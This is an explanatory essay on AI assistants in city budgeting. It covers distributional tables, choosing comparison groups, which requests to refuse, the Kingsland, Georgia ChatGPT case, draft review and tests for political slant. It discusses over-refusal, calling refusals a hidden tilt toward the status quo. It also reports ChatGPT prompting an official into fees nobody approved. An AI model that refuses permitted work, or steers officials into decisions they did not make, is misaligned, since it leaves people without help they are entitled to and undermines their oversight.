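Most cities probably don't have such a survey, and the assistant shouldn't invent its results. It can write: "The city has no figures on service use by income, so staff can't say which households would lose most from the 4% cut. Pool registrations could show which neighborhoods use the pools." In a table comparing the three options, the entry for the cut should be "not known", because leaving it blank while giving the fee's effect to two decimal places would make the cut look painless.

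### What official tables include

The newest British edition, HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026), accompanied the October 2026 budget. Analysts rank households by income after direct taxes and benefits, adjusted for household size, and divide them into ten equal groups. They then estimate how the government's decisions change each group's taxes, benefits and public services, compared with what would have happened without those decisions. Households outside the top 20% gain on average from the 2026 budget in 2027–28, and the poorest gain most as a share of income.

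The Treasury's tables leave out business taxes, regulations such as the minimum wage, and the effects of government borrowing. According to the 2025 edition, they also exclude capital spending, administrative costs and any measure with too little data. The Treasury omits employers' payroll taxes because it can't reliably determine how employers pass them on to households. An assistant that summarizes the 2026 table as "the budget helps the poorest most" would claim more than the Treasury did.

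Averages can also hide differences within a decile. The Resolution Foundation's *Budget balancing act leaves families braced for tough winter* calls the same budget's help with energy bills badly targeted. The think tank and the Treasury could both be right, since a measure can help the poorest tenth on average while giving little to the families in that tenth with the highest heating bills.

In the 2025 edition of these tables, all but the richest 10% of households would gain by 2028–29 from decisions since autumn 2024. In the 2026 edition, the richest 20% would lose. The Treasury warns that consecutive charts "are not directly comparable", partly because the underlying forecasts change, so an assistant could easily misread the two editions by concluding that the latest budget made the second-richest tenth worse off.

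For the 2025 American law, CBO estimated average yearly changes for 2026 to 2034.

| Households by income | Change per year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest tenth | −$1,200 | −3.1% |
| Fifth tenth | +$800 | +0.8% |
| Sixth tenth | +$1,200 | +1.0% |
| Richest tenth | +$13,600 | +2.7% |

In dollars, the richest tenth gains eleven times what the poorest tenth loses, but the poorest tenth's loss is a larger share of its income. Much of that loss comes from lower spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. CBO assigned 47% of the Medicaid changes to patients and 53% to the people who own or work for hospitals, insurers and other providers. If it had assigned everything to patients, its estimate of the poorest tenth's loss would probably have been larger. The estimates exclude the law's effect on economic growth, the cost of the extra debt and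 some tax changes, including larger exemptions from estate tax worth about $210 billion.

CBO also publishes an online tool that lets users choose the years, include or exclude parts of the law, and change how the tool allocates public goods. An AI assistant could do the same for a city. If a council member thinks spreading the 4% cut equally is wrong, the assistant can recalculate the table under another assumption in seconds.

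CBO's regular reports on household income cover changes from every cause, not just policy. According to CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the poorest fifth's income before taxes and government transfers fell from 2019 to 2022, but its income after them rose. CBO's *Distribution of Federal Taxes*, an index of its reports, notes that new policies in 2021 mostly benefited lower- and middle-income households, but inequality still rose, mainly because of profits from selling assets. An assistant that compared incomes before and after a budget could therefore wrongly attribute the effects of a stock market boom to the budget.

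A budget's estimated effect on households also depends on the baseline. *Distributional impact of tax and welfare policies* (2025), from the Economic and Social Research Institute, finds that Ireland's 2026 budget left average household income 1.3% lower than if taxes and benefits had kept pace with prices, and 1.9% lower than if they had kept pace with wages. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (2026) compares 217 estimates from 71 countries and finds that analysts' modeling choices affect whether a carbon tax appears regressive. An assistant that finds one study calling a tax regressive should look for others before repeating the label.

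### Gender budgeting and equality assessments

Gender budgeting examines how taxes and spending affect women and men. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, just over 60% of its members practice it, up from 44% in 2015. In the OECD's 2023 review, 78% of these countries included gender information in their yearly budget documents, but only 48% included assessments of individual measures. The review also lists a lack of impact on budget decisions as a problem, with a figure of 52%, so publishing an analysis evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it.

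British councils also assess how their proposals affect legally protected groups, such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. Some public bodies already use AI to write these assessments, according to The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*. The institute warns that officials may check a polished document less carefully, and that an AI-written assessment with undetected errors may not satisfy the legal duty to consider equality. The institute sells training on the subject, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger. But its legal point seems sound, because an assistant can't consider equality on officials' behalf.

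### Choosing the groups

Each of these methods starts with choosing which groups of people to compare. The Treasury and CBO tables divide households by income. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Budget 2026 to 2027* adds age and other household characteristics, and equality assessments cover race. A city might also compare districts, or people who pay for a service with people who use it.

Politicians disagree about these choices for good reasons. If the example city closes a library branch in a mostly Black neighborhood, an income table may not show the racial effect. Some council members will want to see it, while others will object to officials sorting residents by race.

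Income isn't a perfect measure of need either. The Treasury notes that about 20% of households in the poorest tenth by income are in the top half by spending. Some live on savings, as the pensioner in the $600,000 home might. Others have a bad year and recover. When officials in 2022–23 resurveyed people who had been in Britain's poorest fifth in 2015–16, 60% had moved to a higher fifth.

A sensible starting point is to ask what determines how much someone pays or loses under a particular measure.

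| Measure | Most useful comparison | What an income table could miss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 household fee | Low and high incomes | A person living alone pays as much as a family of six |
| Property tax rise | Homes of different value at the same income | Pensioners in expensive homes |
| Closing the east pool | Districts and age groups | Children who can't get to the other pool |
| Postponing road repairs | Residents now and in ten years | People who pay for the repairs later |

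The last row is the easiest to overlook. If the city saved $8 million by postponing repairs, nobody would pay more this year, and a table of current incomes would show no losers. Similarly, the Treasury table leaves out borrowing and the CBO table leaves out the cost of servicing the extra debt, so a tax cut funded by borrowing looks like a gain that nobody pays for.

The assistant should also include any groups that city policy or the law names for consideration. It should then state which comparisons it made, so that a council member who wants a different one can ask for it.

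### Whether raising it is a political act

Many people would object that an assistant takes a side when it brings up winners and losers without being asked. American politicians have made a similar complaint about CBO, even when it was responding to a request. When CBO published early estimates for the 2025 bill, Jodey Arrington, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee, called them a "smoke and mirrors tactic". The committee's *Budget Chairman on CBO’s Response to Democrat Hypothetical Scenarios* (2025) argues that the analysis reflected the priorities of the Democrats who requested it and counted government resources rather than economic benefits.

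House Budget Committee Democrats' *New CBO Analysis Confirms Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Steals from the Poor* (2025) used CBO's later estimates for the enacted law to support an accusation of theft, a word CBO had not used.

The Republicans had a point about measurement, because a table like CBO's counts a lost benefit as a loss even if the rule that removed it later leads the person to find a better job. Whether a work requirement leads people to better jobs needs separate evidence. The assistant should therefore describe such figures as changes in money and services, not in wellbeing.

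Leaving the figures out is political too. In 2010 Britain's Conservative chancellor, George Osborne, began publishing detailed tables of how each budget affected households at different income levels. The Treasury stopped after the 2015 election, and The Independent reported that the change coincided with outside analyses showing that recent budgets had tended to shift money from the poor to higher earners.

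In *Distributional Analysis*, Osborne (2015) defended a replacement that compared how taxes and public spending were divided before and after the government's changes. It showed the richest fifth paying a greater proportion of taxes. But proportions can hide losses. If a government spends $10,000 on services for each poor household and $5,000 for each rich one, then cuts both amounts by 10%, each group's share of spending stays the same. The poor household loses $1,000, or 5% of a $20,000 income, while the rich one loses $500, or 0.5% of a $100,000 income.

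Andrew Tyrie, the chair of the Treasury Committee and a fellow Conservative, also complained that Osborne's new analysis no longer covered the budget's effect on household incomes (Jones, 2015, *Tyrie criticises Osborne's Budget analysis*). By September 2016 the Treasury had hinted that it might bring back the detailed version (Foster, 2016, *Treasury hints at return of analysis revealing Budget winners and losers*).

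In the example city, a memo that gives only "$200 per household" helps the fee's supporters, and one that leaves out the pensioner helps the property tax's supporters. OpenAI's rules against concealing relevant facts also support including both facts. But knowing that an omission favors someone isn't enough to decide which effects to mention, because the assistant could still report only those that embarrass one party.

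The best protection is to apply the same test to tax rises and spending cuts, including when the losers are rich. Falkirk Council's *Budget EPIA reports 2025-2026* lists equality and poverty assessments for savings, for fees and charges, and for council tax, the local property tax. An assistant that reports what the fee costs poor households should also report what the property tax costs owners of expensive homes and what people who use the services lose from the cut. It should report gains the same way. If the city later abolished the fee, the assistant should note that a household on $25,000 would save the same 0.8% of its income.

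A table that lists only who pays the fee makes the fee look like a pure loss, even though it preserves $8 million of services. For a fair comparison, the assistant should show the options side by side, with the charges and lost services for each.

Part of the objection still holds. An assistant that routinely reports who gains and loses draws more attention to distribution than to other things the council might care about, such as whether a tax would drive away employers. Someone who thinks a tax should be judged by its effect on growth could fairly regard that as a bias. The assistant can reduce this bias by applying the same four conditions to any large effect hidden in the draft, and by letting the council set the threshold in advance, so that elected officials make what is still a political choice.

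Unrequested comments can cause problems even when they are accurate. "It is important to consider the impact on vulnerable communities" gives a budget officer nothing to check and implies that the officer hadn't thought of it. "The fee is 0.8% of a $25,000 income and 0.1% of a $200,000 income" lets readers draw their own conclusions. If the assistant attached a warning to each of 200 budget lines, the officer would soon stop reading the warnings and might miss the three that mattered. Once the council has seen the figures and chosen the fee, the assistant should help write the bills without raising the subject again.

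## When to refuse, and what to refuse

An assistant can refuse a job, or it can do the job and refuse to make a particular claim. If a budget officer wants the "optimal budget" by Friday, the assistant should nearly always write the draft but not call it optimal, because refusing the job would leave the officer without a draft. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* has a similar rule. A model that can't carry out one instruction should say so and attempt the rest, and it should refuse outright only if there is no way to proceed.

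### Three answers to a request for the optimal budget

Suppose the example city's budget officer writes, "Give me the optimal budget to close the $8 million gap." Here is a poor answer:

> The best budget combines a $100 household fee with a 2% cut to every department. It closes the gap and balances fairness with fiscal responsibility.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer doesn't state a goal, so the officer can't tell why this mix is better than the same cut with a $0.40 property tax rise. The word "fairness" also hides that the fee takes 0.4% of a $25,000 income and 0.05% of a $200,000 one.

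An evasive answer might read:

> Closing a budget gap involves difficult tradeoffs between the low taxes some residents value and the services others want to protect. Elected officials should make this decision.

All of this is true, but the officer still has an $8 million gap. The officer will probably now write the draft alone, starting from last year's spreadsheet, and make the same choice without seeing the alternatives.

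A good answer includes a draft and a conditional recommendation:

> Both drafts balance, but I haven't called either optimal because the council hasn't said whether it would rather avoid new charges or keep current services. Draft A, which cuts every department by 4%, is better if avoiding new charges matters most. Parks would get $10.08 million, which is $80,000 more than last year but $420,000 less than the same service will cost. Draft B, which raises $8 million, is better if keeping current services matters most. The spreadsheet can switch between raising the money with a $200 fee on every household and raising it with a property tax increase of $0.80 per $1,000. The tax increase would cost less than the fee for homes worth under $250,000 and more for homes worth over that. Has the mayor ruled out new charges? If so, Draft A is the better choice.

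The assistant can call a budget "optimal" when the council has set a goal that determines which budget is best. Suppose the council resolves that no household should pay more than $100 in new charges and that the city should cut services as little as possible. New charges can then raise at most 40,000 × $100 = $4 million, and only a flat fee raises that much, because a property tax that cost the most expensive home $100 would cost the others less. The assistant should say that the best budget for this goal is a $100 fee with a 2% cut. These are the same figures as in the poor answer, but the council's goal now justifies them.

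### Five requests, from a label to discrimination

The mildest of these requests is for a flattering label. Suppose the mayor exempts the police, whose current service will cost $52.5 million, from cuts, and the budget officer wants the council memo to call this decision "data-driven". The assistant can report relevant data, such as a rise in emergency calls, and then write, "The mayor proposes to exempt the police. Every other department would take a cut of 5.4% instead of 4%." It should leave out the label and explain to the officer that call records may show that the police are busier, but not that a faster response is worth more than a library's Saturday hours. If the mayor wants the phrase in a speech, where the audience expects advocacy, the assistant can suggest "I looked at the call figures, and I'm putting safety first", which is more accurate and probably more persuasive.

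Hiding a cut inside a reorganization is more serious, because the council could vote for the cut without knowing it. Suppose a plan to merge parks and libraries would save $700,000, with $200,000 coming from having one director instead of two and $500,000 from closing the library branches on Saturdays. The officer asks for a single line, "administrative savings from reorganization: $700,000". The assistant can write up the merger and even open with it, but it should decline to combine the two savings, because the Saturday closures need their own line, with the hours lost. It can also warn the officer that a council member who learns about the closures from an angry parent will start to doubt the rest of the budget.

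Invented savings make a budget false. If the officer writes "put in $2 million of efficiencies so it balances" and staff have found only $300,000, the assistant should enter $300,000 and show the other $1.7 million as a gap. The council may set departments a savings target, which is honest if the assistant labels it a target and notes that nobody has yet found the money. The assistant should also explain that if the money hasn't been found by midyear, the city would have to cut $1.7 million from six months of spending instead of twelve, which would make each month's cut twice as large.

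Skipping a required public hearing also deprives residents of a chance to comment on the budget. Suppose the council is due to vote on Monday, the law requires a hearing at least a week before, and nobody has held one. The officer asks for an agenda that describes last month's staff workshop as the hearing. The assistant should decline to write that description, but it can write the public notice, a timetable with the earliest lawful vote, and a short note explaining the delay to the council. OpenAI's 2025 rules also prohibit using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", though the company probably had larger efforts in mind than a single city's agenda.

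The assistant could be wrong about the law, or the city might have a lawful emergency procedure, so the assistant should tell the officer which rule it thinks applies and suggest asking the city attorney. The attorney may also use AI, but *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (McKamie, 2026) advises Texas city attorneys that accuracy and professional judgement remain "non-delegable duties" when they do.

The most serious request is to allocate money by a protected trait, such as race, to a group's disadvantage. Suppose the officer wants to move road repairs out of neighborhoods where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, because few of them vote. The assistant should refuse, since no rewording would make the allocation acceptable. It should also refuse to use a stand-in, such as voter turnout, to reach the same result. It should tell the officer plainly that the request is discriminatory and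 probably illegal. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The assistant can offer a repair list ranked by road condition and traffic instead.

Plenty of legitimate budget work involves protected traits. A city may pay for wheelchair ramps, translate tax notices or offer pensioners a discount, and a council may want to know how closing a branch would affect Black residents. An assistant that refused every request containing the word "race" would block analysis that could expose a discriminatory road plan.

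### What happened in Kingsland, Georgia

An official's request about a missing hearing became public in November 2026. Steven Hsieh, reporting for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), filed more than 150 records requests with more than 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. Some governments refused, many were still searching when the story appeared, and a few sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, handed over 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from a free account, covering almost three years.

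According to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the investigation, Spell at first used ChatGPT mostly for routine work such as revising emails. By 2025, Spell was using it to draft local laws. In one session that October, ChatGPT wrote an ordinance on water backflow (water flowing the wrong way through pipes), then offered to add a fee resolution and a guide for staff and customers. Spell answered "yes" to each offer, and the whole session took about three minutes.

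The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the water superintendent later told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. Over ten years a customer would pay $250 instead of $25, though apparently no official had decided on this. The superintendent also didn't recognize another of the water fees, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

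Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text if it needs no changes. That would be reasonable if the reviewers could explain the text, but when Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) adds that nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before the votes and that the city has no documented policy on AI use.

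In December 2025, Spell found data center rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on March 9, 2026, after one member praised whoever had put it together. It restricted large data centers to light and heavy industrial zones, though Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. DeKalb County's draft rules (2025) covered a heavy industrial district, so the phrase probably came from there. The ordinance also let the city manager waive its requirement on cooling systems. DeKalb's commission unanimously rejected its version in June, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

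Kingsland had held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell says this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell learned about the missing hearing at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local river group. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

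In May, Spell apologized in a published city notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The businessman withdrew the rezoning request that month, and the council later rescinded the ordinance.

*City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Spell's request but not the chatbot's reply. The request may have been honest. If the original email admitted to breaking the law before any lawyer had looked at the question, a careful colleague would have changed it too. An assistant could have written: "The council adopted the ordinance on March 9 without a public hearing. We are asking our attorney whether state law required one, and I will send you the answer." This version tells Floore the key fact, that there was no hearing, without admitting to breaking the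 law. The assistant should have declined to write that the city had followed every required step.

The assistant could also have mentioned that the conversation might become public, which later happened. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) tells cities in that neighboring state that broad exemptions from disclosure are rare for AI records. An official who knows the conversation could be disclosed may choose the honest version without an argument.

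### What carries over to budgets

The Kingsland ordinance concerned land use, but Georgia cities must also hold a hearing before adopting a budget, and the City of Statesboro's *Council Minutes* (2025) record another before a vote on the property tax rate. Officials can miss required steps even when they don't use AI. Georgia requires a newspaper notice 15 to 45 days before a zoning hearing, and Jones County rescinded its data center rules because it had published the notice too late, according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers* (2025).

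An assistant can therefore do more good when writing the first draft than when helping an official with the apology. In December, Spell could have written a two-line note about the hearing and the notice with almost no effort. A budget draft should come with the same kind of note, because a missed step may be harder to repair. Kingsland could return to its old zoning rules when it withdrew its ordinance, but a city that has to withdraw its budget in the last week of the fiscal year may have no legal authority to spend.

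The water fees are the closest parallel to budget work. According to Guillaud, by April 2025 ChatGPT was ending more than half of its replies to Spell with an offer to do more. Such an offer is useful for formatting a table, but "Would you like me to add a fee schedule?" invites a busy official to set charges by typing one word. A budget assistant should ask how much the city needs to raise, whether the charge is yearly or one-time, and who has approved it. It should also point out any clause that gives the requester new powers, such as letting the budget officer move money between departments without a council vote.

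### When a refusal takes a side

An assistant that refuses too readily can also influence a budget. OpenAI's 2025 rules count refusing to discuss a controversial topic as a way of steering people. If an assistant won't draft a property tax increase because taxes are political, the budget officer still has to submit a balanced budget, and an across-the-board cut is the easiest cut to write. Last year's allocations also stay in place unless somebody writes a proposal to change them. Refusals therefore tend to favor the status quo, even when the assistant has no preference for it.

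Refusing everyone equally wouldn't solve this, because a council member with no staff would lose more help than a mayor with a budget office.

Officials who want an answer rather than a discussion of their goals can still get one from a conditional recommendation, such as "If you want to avoid new charges, cut every department by 4%." Once the mayor has ruled out new charges, the assistant can drop the "if". The assistant is being evasive only if it attaches a dozen conditions or keeps asking after the mayor has decided. When officials don't yet know what they want, two finished drafts may help them find out.

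A harder objection to answer is that nobody elected the assistant, so it has no business judging officials' requests. If it refused to draft budgets on the grounds that they were cruel, its developer would have a veto over lawful decisions in every city that used it. The assistant should therefore draft a library closure, a flat fee or a police exemption when the responsible officials want it, however unwise the choice looks. The drawback is that a lawful, honestly described budget can still do a lot of harm, though voters can remove the officials who adopted it.

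The five refusals are narrower. They cover unsupported or misleading statements, discrimination, and attempts to bypass the people entitled to decide or be heard. Officials remain free to pursue any lawful policy. For example, if a council thinks budget hearings are a waste of time, the assistant can help it write a letter asking the state legislature to abolish them.

Even within these limits, the assistant has some power, since people can disagree about whether a phrase is misleading or a hearing is necessary. It should use that power openly by naming the sentence it left out, explaining why, and finishing everything else. It shouldn't contact the council or a reporter on its own initiative. The budget officer can still add "data-driven" to the memo and is then responsible for the claim.

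## Checking the draft before the council sees it

Somebody in the budget office should review the draft before it goes into the council packet, ideally someone other than the person who wrote the prompts. The prompt writer already knows what the draft is supposed to say and will tend to read it that way. The review has four steps.

1. Reconcile the totals in a spreadsheet instead of asking the assistant to check its own work. Start from the adopted budget and add each proposed change. Rounding alone can break the balance. If the mayor exempts the police and the draft cuts everyone else by 5.4%, the cut saves $7.965 million and leaves the example city $35,000 short.
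2. Check each claim against local law and the current fee schedule. Wherever the draft says "must" or "requires", find the section of the code or contract. For each new charge, look for an existing one, since Palm Coast's draft proposed a stormwater fee the city already had.
3. List every assumption. The assistant can supply a first list, but the reviewer should also search the spreadsheet for typed-in numbers that aren't on it. For example, the $200 fee raises $8 million only if all 40,000 households pay. If 5% don't, the city is $400,000 short.
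4. Mark each value judgement with the name of whoever made it and the place where they recorded it.

For the example city, the fourth step might produce a table like this.

| Choice in the draft | Who made it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No cut for the police | The mayor | Instructions to departments |
| The same percentage cut for everyone else | The budget officer, as a placeholder | Note at the top of the draft |
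| Budget for $192 million of revenue | The council | Forecasting policy |
| Close the east pool | Nobody | Nowhere |

The officer should take the last row to the mayor before the draft goes any further. Somebody has to answer for the closure at the hearing, and an AI "cannot sit at the council table" (Widigan, 2026, *AI can accelerate municipal finance. It cannot own the numbers*).

Software that ranks programs should be reviewed the same way. According to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Budgeting*, an AI system in Collier County identified nearly 500 programs and found millions in savings by aligning spending with "community priorities". A reviewer would want to know who set those priorities and who scored the programs against them.

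Budget arguments that AI helped to write can reach officials who never use it themselves. In the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), the municipal court reported using AI to find information to justify budget requests, such as one to hire a security guard. The finance department told the auditors it used no AI tools.

### Three tests of slant

These steps catch errors and missing decisions, but they won't show whether the assistant leans toward one side. To find that out, the officer has to compare several answers from the same version of the model, each from a new conversation with any memory turned off.

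The simplest test is to repeat a request and compare the answers. Suppose the officer asks the assistant ten times to divide the $8 million of cuts among departments, and it cuts parks by 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8%. Parks would lose between $210,000 and $840,000, depending on which draft the council saw. The request evidently doesn't settle the figure, so the officer should get one from the mayor. Averaging the ten drafts wouldn't help, because it would only measure the model's tendencies more precisely. Consistent answers don't prove neutrality either. Claude's pension figures for Spain hardly varied between runs, yet they were far from GPT-4o's.

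The second test checks whether the assistant gives equal help to requests with opposing politics. The officer asks for a plan that closes the gap entirely with cuts, then for one that closes it entirely with taxes and fees, and compares the effort, caveats and tone. Suppose the first request produces a finished table with an amount for every department and one caution about service levels, while the second produces three general ideas without figures, four warnings about struggling families and the word "burden" six times. In that case, the assistant has favored cuts by doing less work on the tax and fee plan and discouraging the officer from choosing it.

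Some differences between the plans are legitimate. If state law requires a special notice for a tax increase, only the tax plan should mention it. The reviewer should set such differences aside before counting. The reviewer should then ask two colleagues who disagree about taxes to read both plans, because people find it hard to notice a slant in text they agree with.

In the third test, the officer changes the baseline or the order of the options but keeps the facts the same. One request could call the $10.2 million for parks an increase, and another could call it a cut. Both would include last year's $10.0 million and the $10.5 million cost of current services. If the assistant accepts the "increase" but recommends restoring $300,000 after the "cut", the wording has changed its advice.

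To test whether the order of the options affects the assistant's choice, the officer can list the fee, the property tax and the across-the-board cut in all six possible orders, run each order five times and make the assistant pick one option each time. Each option comes first in ten of the thirty runs. If order has no effect, the assistant should pick the first option about ten times, with only about a 2% chance of picking it sixteen or more times. The forced picks are only for the test and don't belong in the draft.

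### How many runs are enough

One run of each version means very little, because two runs of the same version can differ just as much. The number needed depends on how much the answers vary and how small a difference the officer cares about. A common rule of thumb is

runs per version = 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differ from each other, and *d* is the smallest difference worth finding. With this many runs, the officer has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. In the ten parks figures above, *s* is about 1.8 percentage points.

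| Difference in the parks cut | In dollars | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $210,000 | 14 |
| 1 point | $105,000 | 54 |
| Half a point | $52,500 | 214 |

Ten runs are therefore enough to show that a figure is unstable, but too few to establish a slight bias. The ten drafts cut parks by 5% on average, which looks harsher than an even 4% cut, but the model's average over many more runs could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%.

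Twenty runs of each version is a reasonable minimum, and is usually enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 points, or $170,000 for parks. OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* describes a test that also uses twenty runs. A short script can do the repetition, so most of the time goes into reading the results.

Small counts can also mislead. Suppose the officer runs the cuts request and the tax request ten times each, and seven of the tax plans and three of the cuts plans warn about harm to residents. The assistant may still be treating both sides alike, since chance alone would split ten warnings at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. For an eight-to-two split, the figure is about 2%.

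The officer should also choose which lines to compare before looking at the results. In a budget with twenty departments, on average one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level even if the assistant has no bias. A small city probably can't do all this every spring, but an association of cities could test each major model once and share the results. Each city would then need to repeat only a few of the tests with its own figures, and rerun them whenever its supplier changed the model.

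### How OpenAI tests its models

Developers run larger tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. Another model then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, for five faults:

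- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. They stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and more on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. A budget officer can reduce the risk of bias by summarizing an angry email in plain terms instead of pasting it into the request.

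OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, so it is weak evidence about bias in a budget office, where nearly every request involves public policy.

OpenAI wrote the questions, the model answers and the grading instructions, and used one of its products to grade others. Publishing the method makes the evaluation easier to criticize, but doesn't make it independent evidence. A less favorable outside study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics (Harrison, 2025). Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, so a city may be able to reduce the problem through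 its assistant's standing instructions.

OpenAI's other test covers its whole rulebook. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 rules, or fewer than three per rule. A grading model scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the middle score is 6 or 7. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important or common each situation is. The conversations are also simple and everyday, so a good score on objectivity would be weak evidence of how a model handles a forty-page budget with a mayor's instructions attached.

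### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

The US government has made political neutrality a condition of buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then set out how agencies should apply it. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

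Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. They can also ask for the results of bias tests. For these tests, the memo suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, similar to the swap between cuts and taxes. The Department of Energy (2026) was among the agencies that issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

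The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many federal purchasing contracts, changed its own version several times. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. The final clause is milder, and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty.

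The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though it is still agency policy rather than a formal regulation. One law firm expects formal rulemaking to follow, according to its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Under the final clause, the government can run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. The June draft let it keep the test questions secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Secret questions are harder for a supplier to train for, but they prevent anyone outside the government from checking whether the test is slanted. A city would face the same problem if its mayor's office alone decided what counted as bias, so the council should approve the test questions too.

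These rules don't bind cities, but a city can ask suppliers for the same documents. It could also copy the clause's requirement that a contractor report, within seven days, any material change that makes a model's outputs more biased or less truthful.

### Slant in the amounts

Both OpenAI's test and the federal rules focus on a model's statements, but a budget assistant also sets amounts. Suppose an assistant argues equally well for libraries and roads, in the same tone, and never offers an opinion, but cuts libraries by 8% and roads by 2% in every draft. It could still get a perfect score on all five of OpenAI's measures. The federal ban on partisan judgements probably wouldn't cover these cuts either, because it applies to judgements that developers build in intentionally, and a tendency to favor roads may come from training data that nobody chose for that purpose.

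Models that seem similar when they give advice can still differ greatly when forced to choose, but there seems to be no standard public test of how they allocate money.

Such a test would be harder to design than a test of wording. A grader can compare an answer about immigration with a balanced one, but there is no balanced division of a budget between libraries and roads. Last year's budget reflects old bargains, and an equal split would ignore what services cost. The three tests therefore compare the assistant's drafts with each other. They can show that a parks cut depends on the wording of a request or the order of a list, which nobody could defend as a reason for the cut. But they can't show that a cut is right, and an assistant that always favors roads will pass them. The only protection against a consistent bias is the fourth step of the review, because the reviewer will find that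 nobody chose the 8% cut to libraries.

### What to tell the council

Officials often don't disclose that they used AI. RANGE Media's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* draws on thousands of pages of chat logs that reporters obtained. Under state guidance, officials should label AI-generated documents, but none of the records reviewed for the story had a label. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a mayor's letter supporting a grant application. About half the sentences in the letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text.

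Pennsylvania's written policy is stricter. State employees must prominently disclose even partial use of generative AI and name the system and version. But when reporters found that a state housing plan resembled an employee's ChatGPT session, the governor's office said the session "did not meaningfully influence" the plan and no disclosure was necessary, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). That may be true, since the overlapping proposals are common. Still, a disclosure rule is easy to avoid when the people who used AI decide whether it mattered.

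Disclosing everything would be tedious, and a council doesn't need to know that an assistant fixed the commas. A better rule for a budget is to disclose any use in which the assistant supplied an amount, ranked options or wrote the reasons for a choice. A general label such as "prepared with AI assistance" doesn't help a council member decide what to question. The example city's note could say:

> The budget office used an AI assistant (name and version) to calculate the options table and draft pages 4 to 9. Staff checked the totals against the ledger. The mayor chose to exempt the police from cuts. The equal cut for other departments is the budget officer's placeholder, and the council may want to change it. The city clerk has the prompts.

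Some members may distrust the whole draft after reading this, even the parts staff did themselves. But it would probably be worse for members to learn about the assistant from a reporter, as Kingsland's council could have.

### Whether prompts are public records

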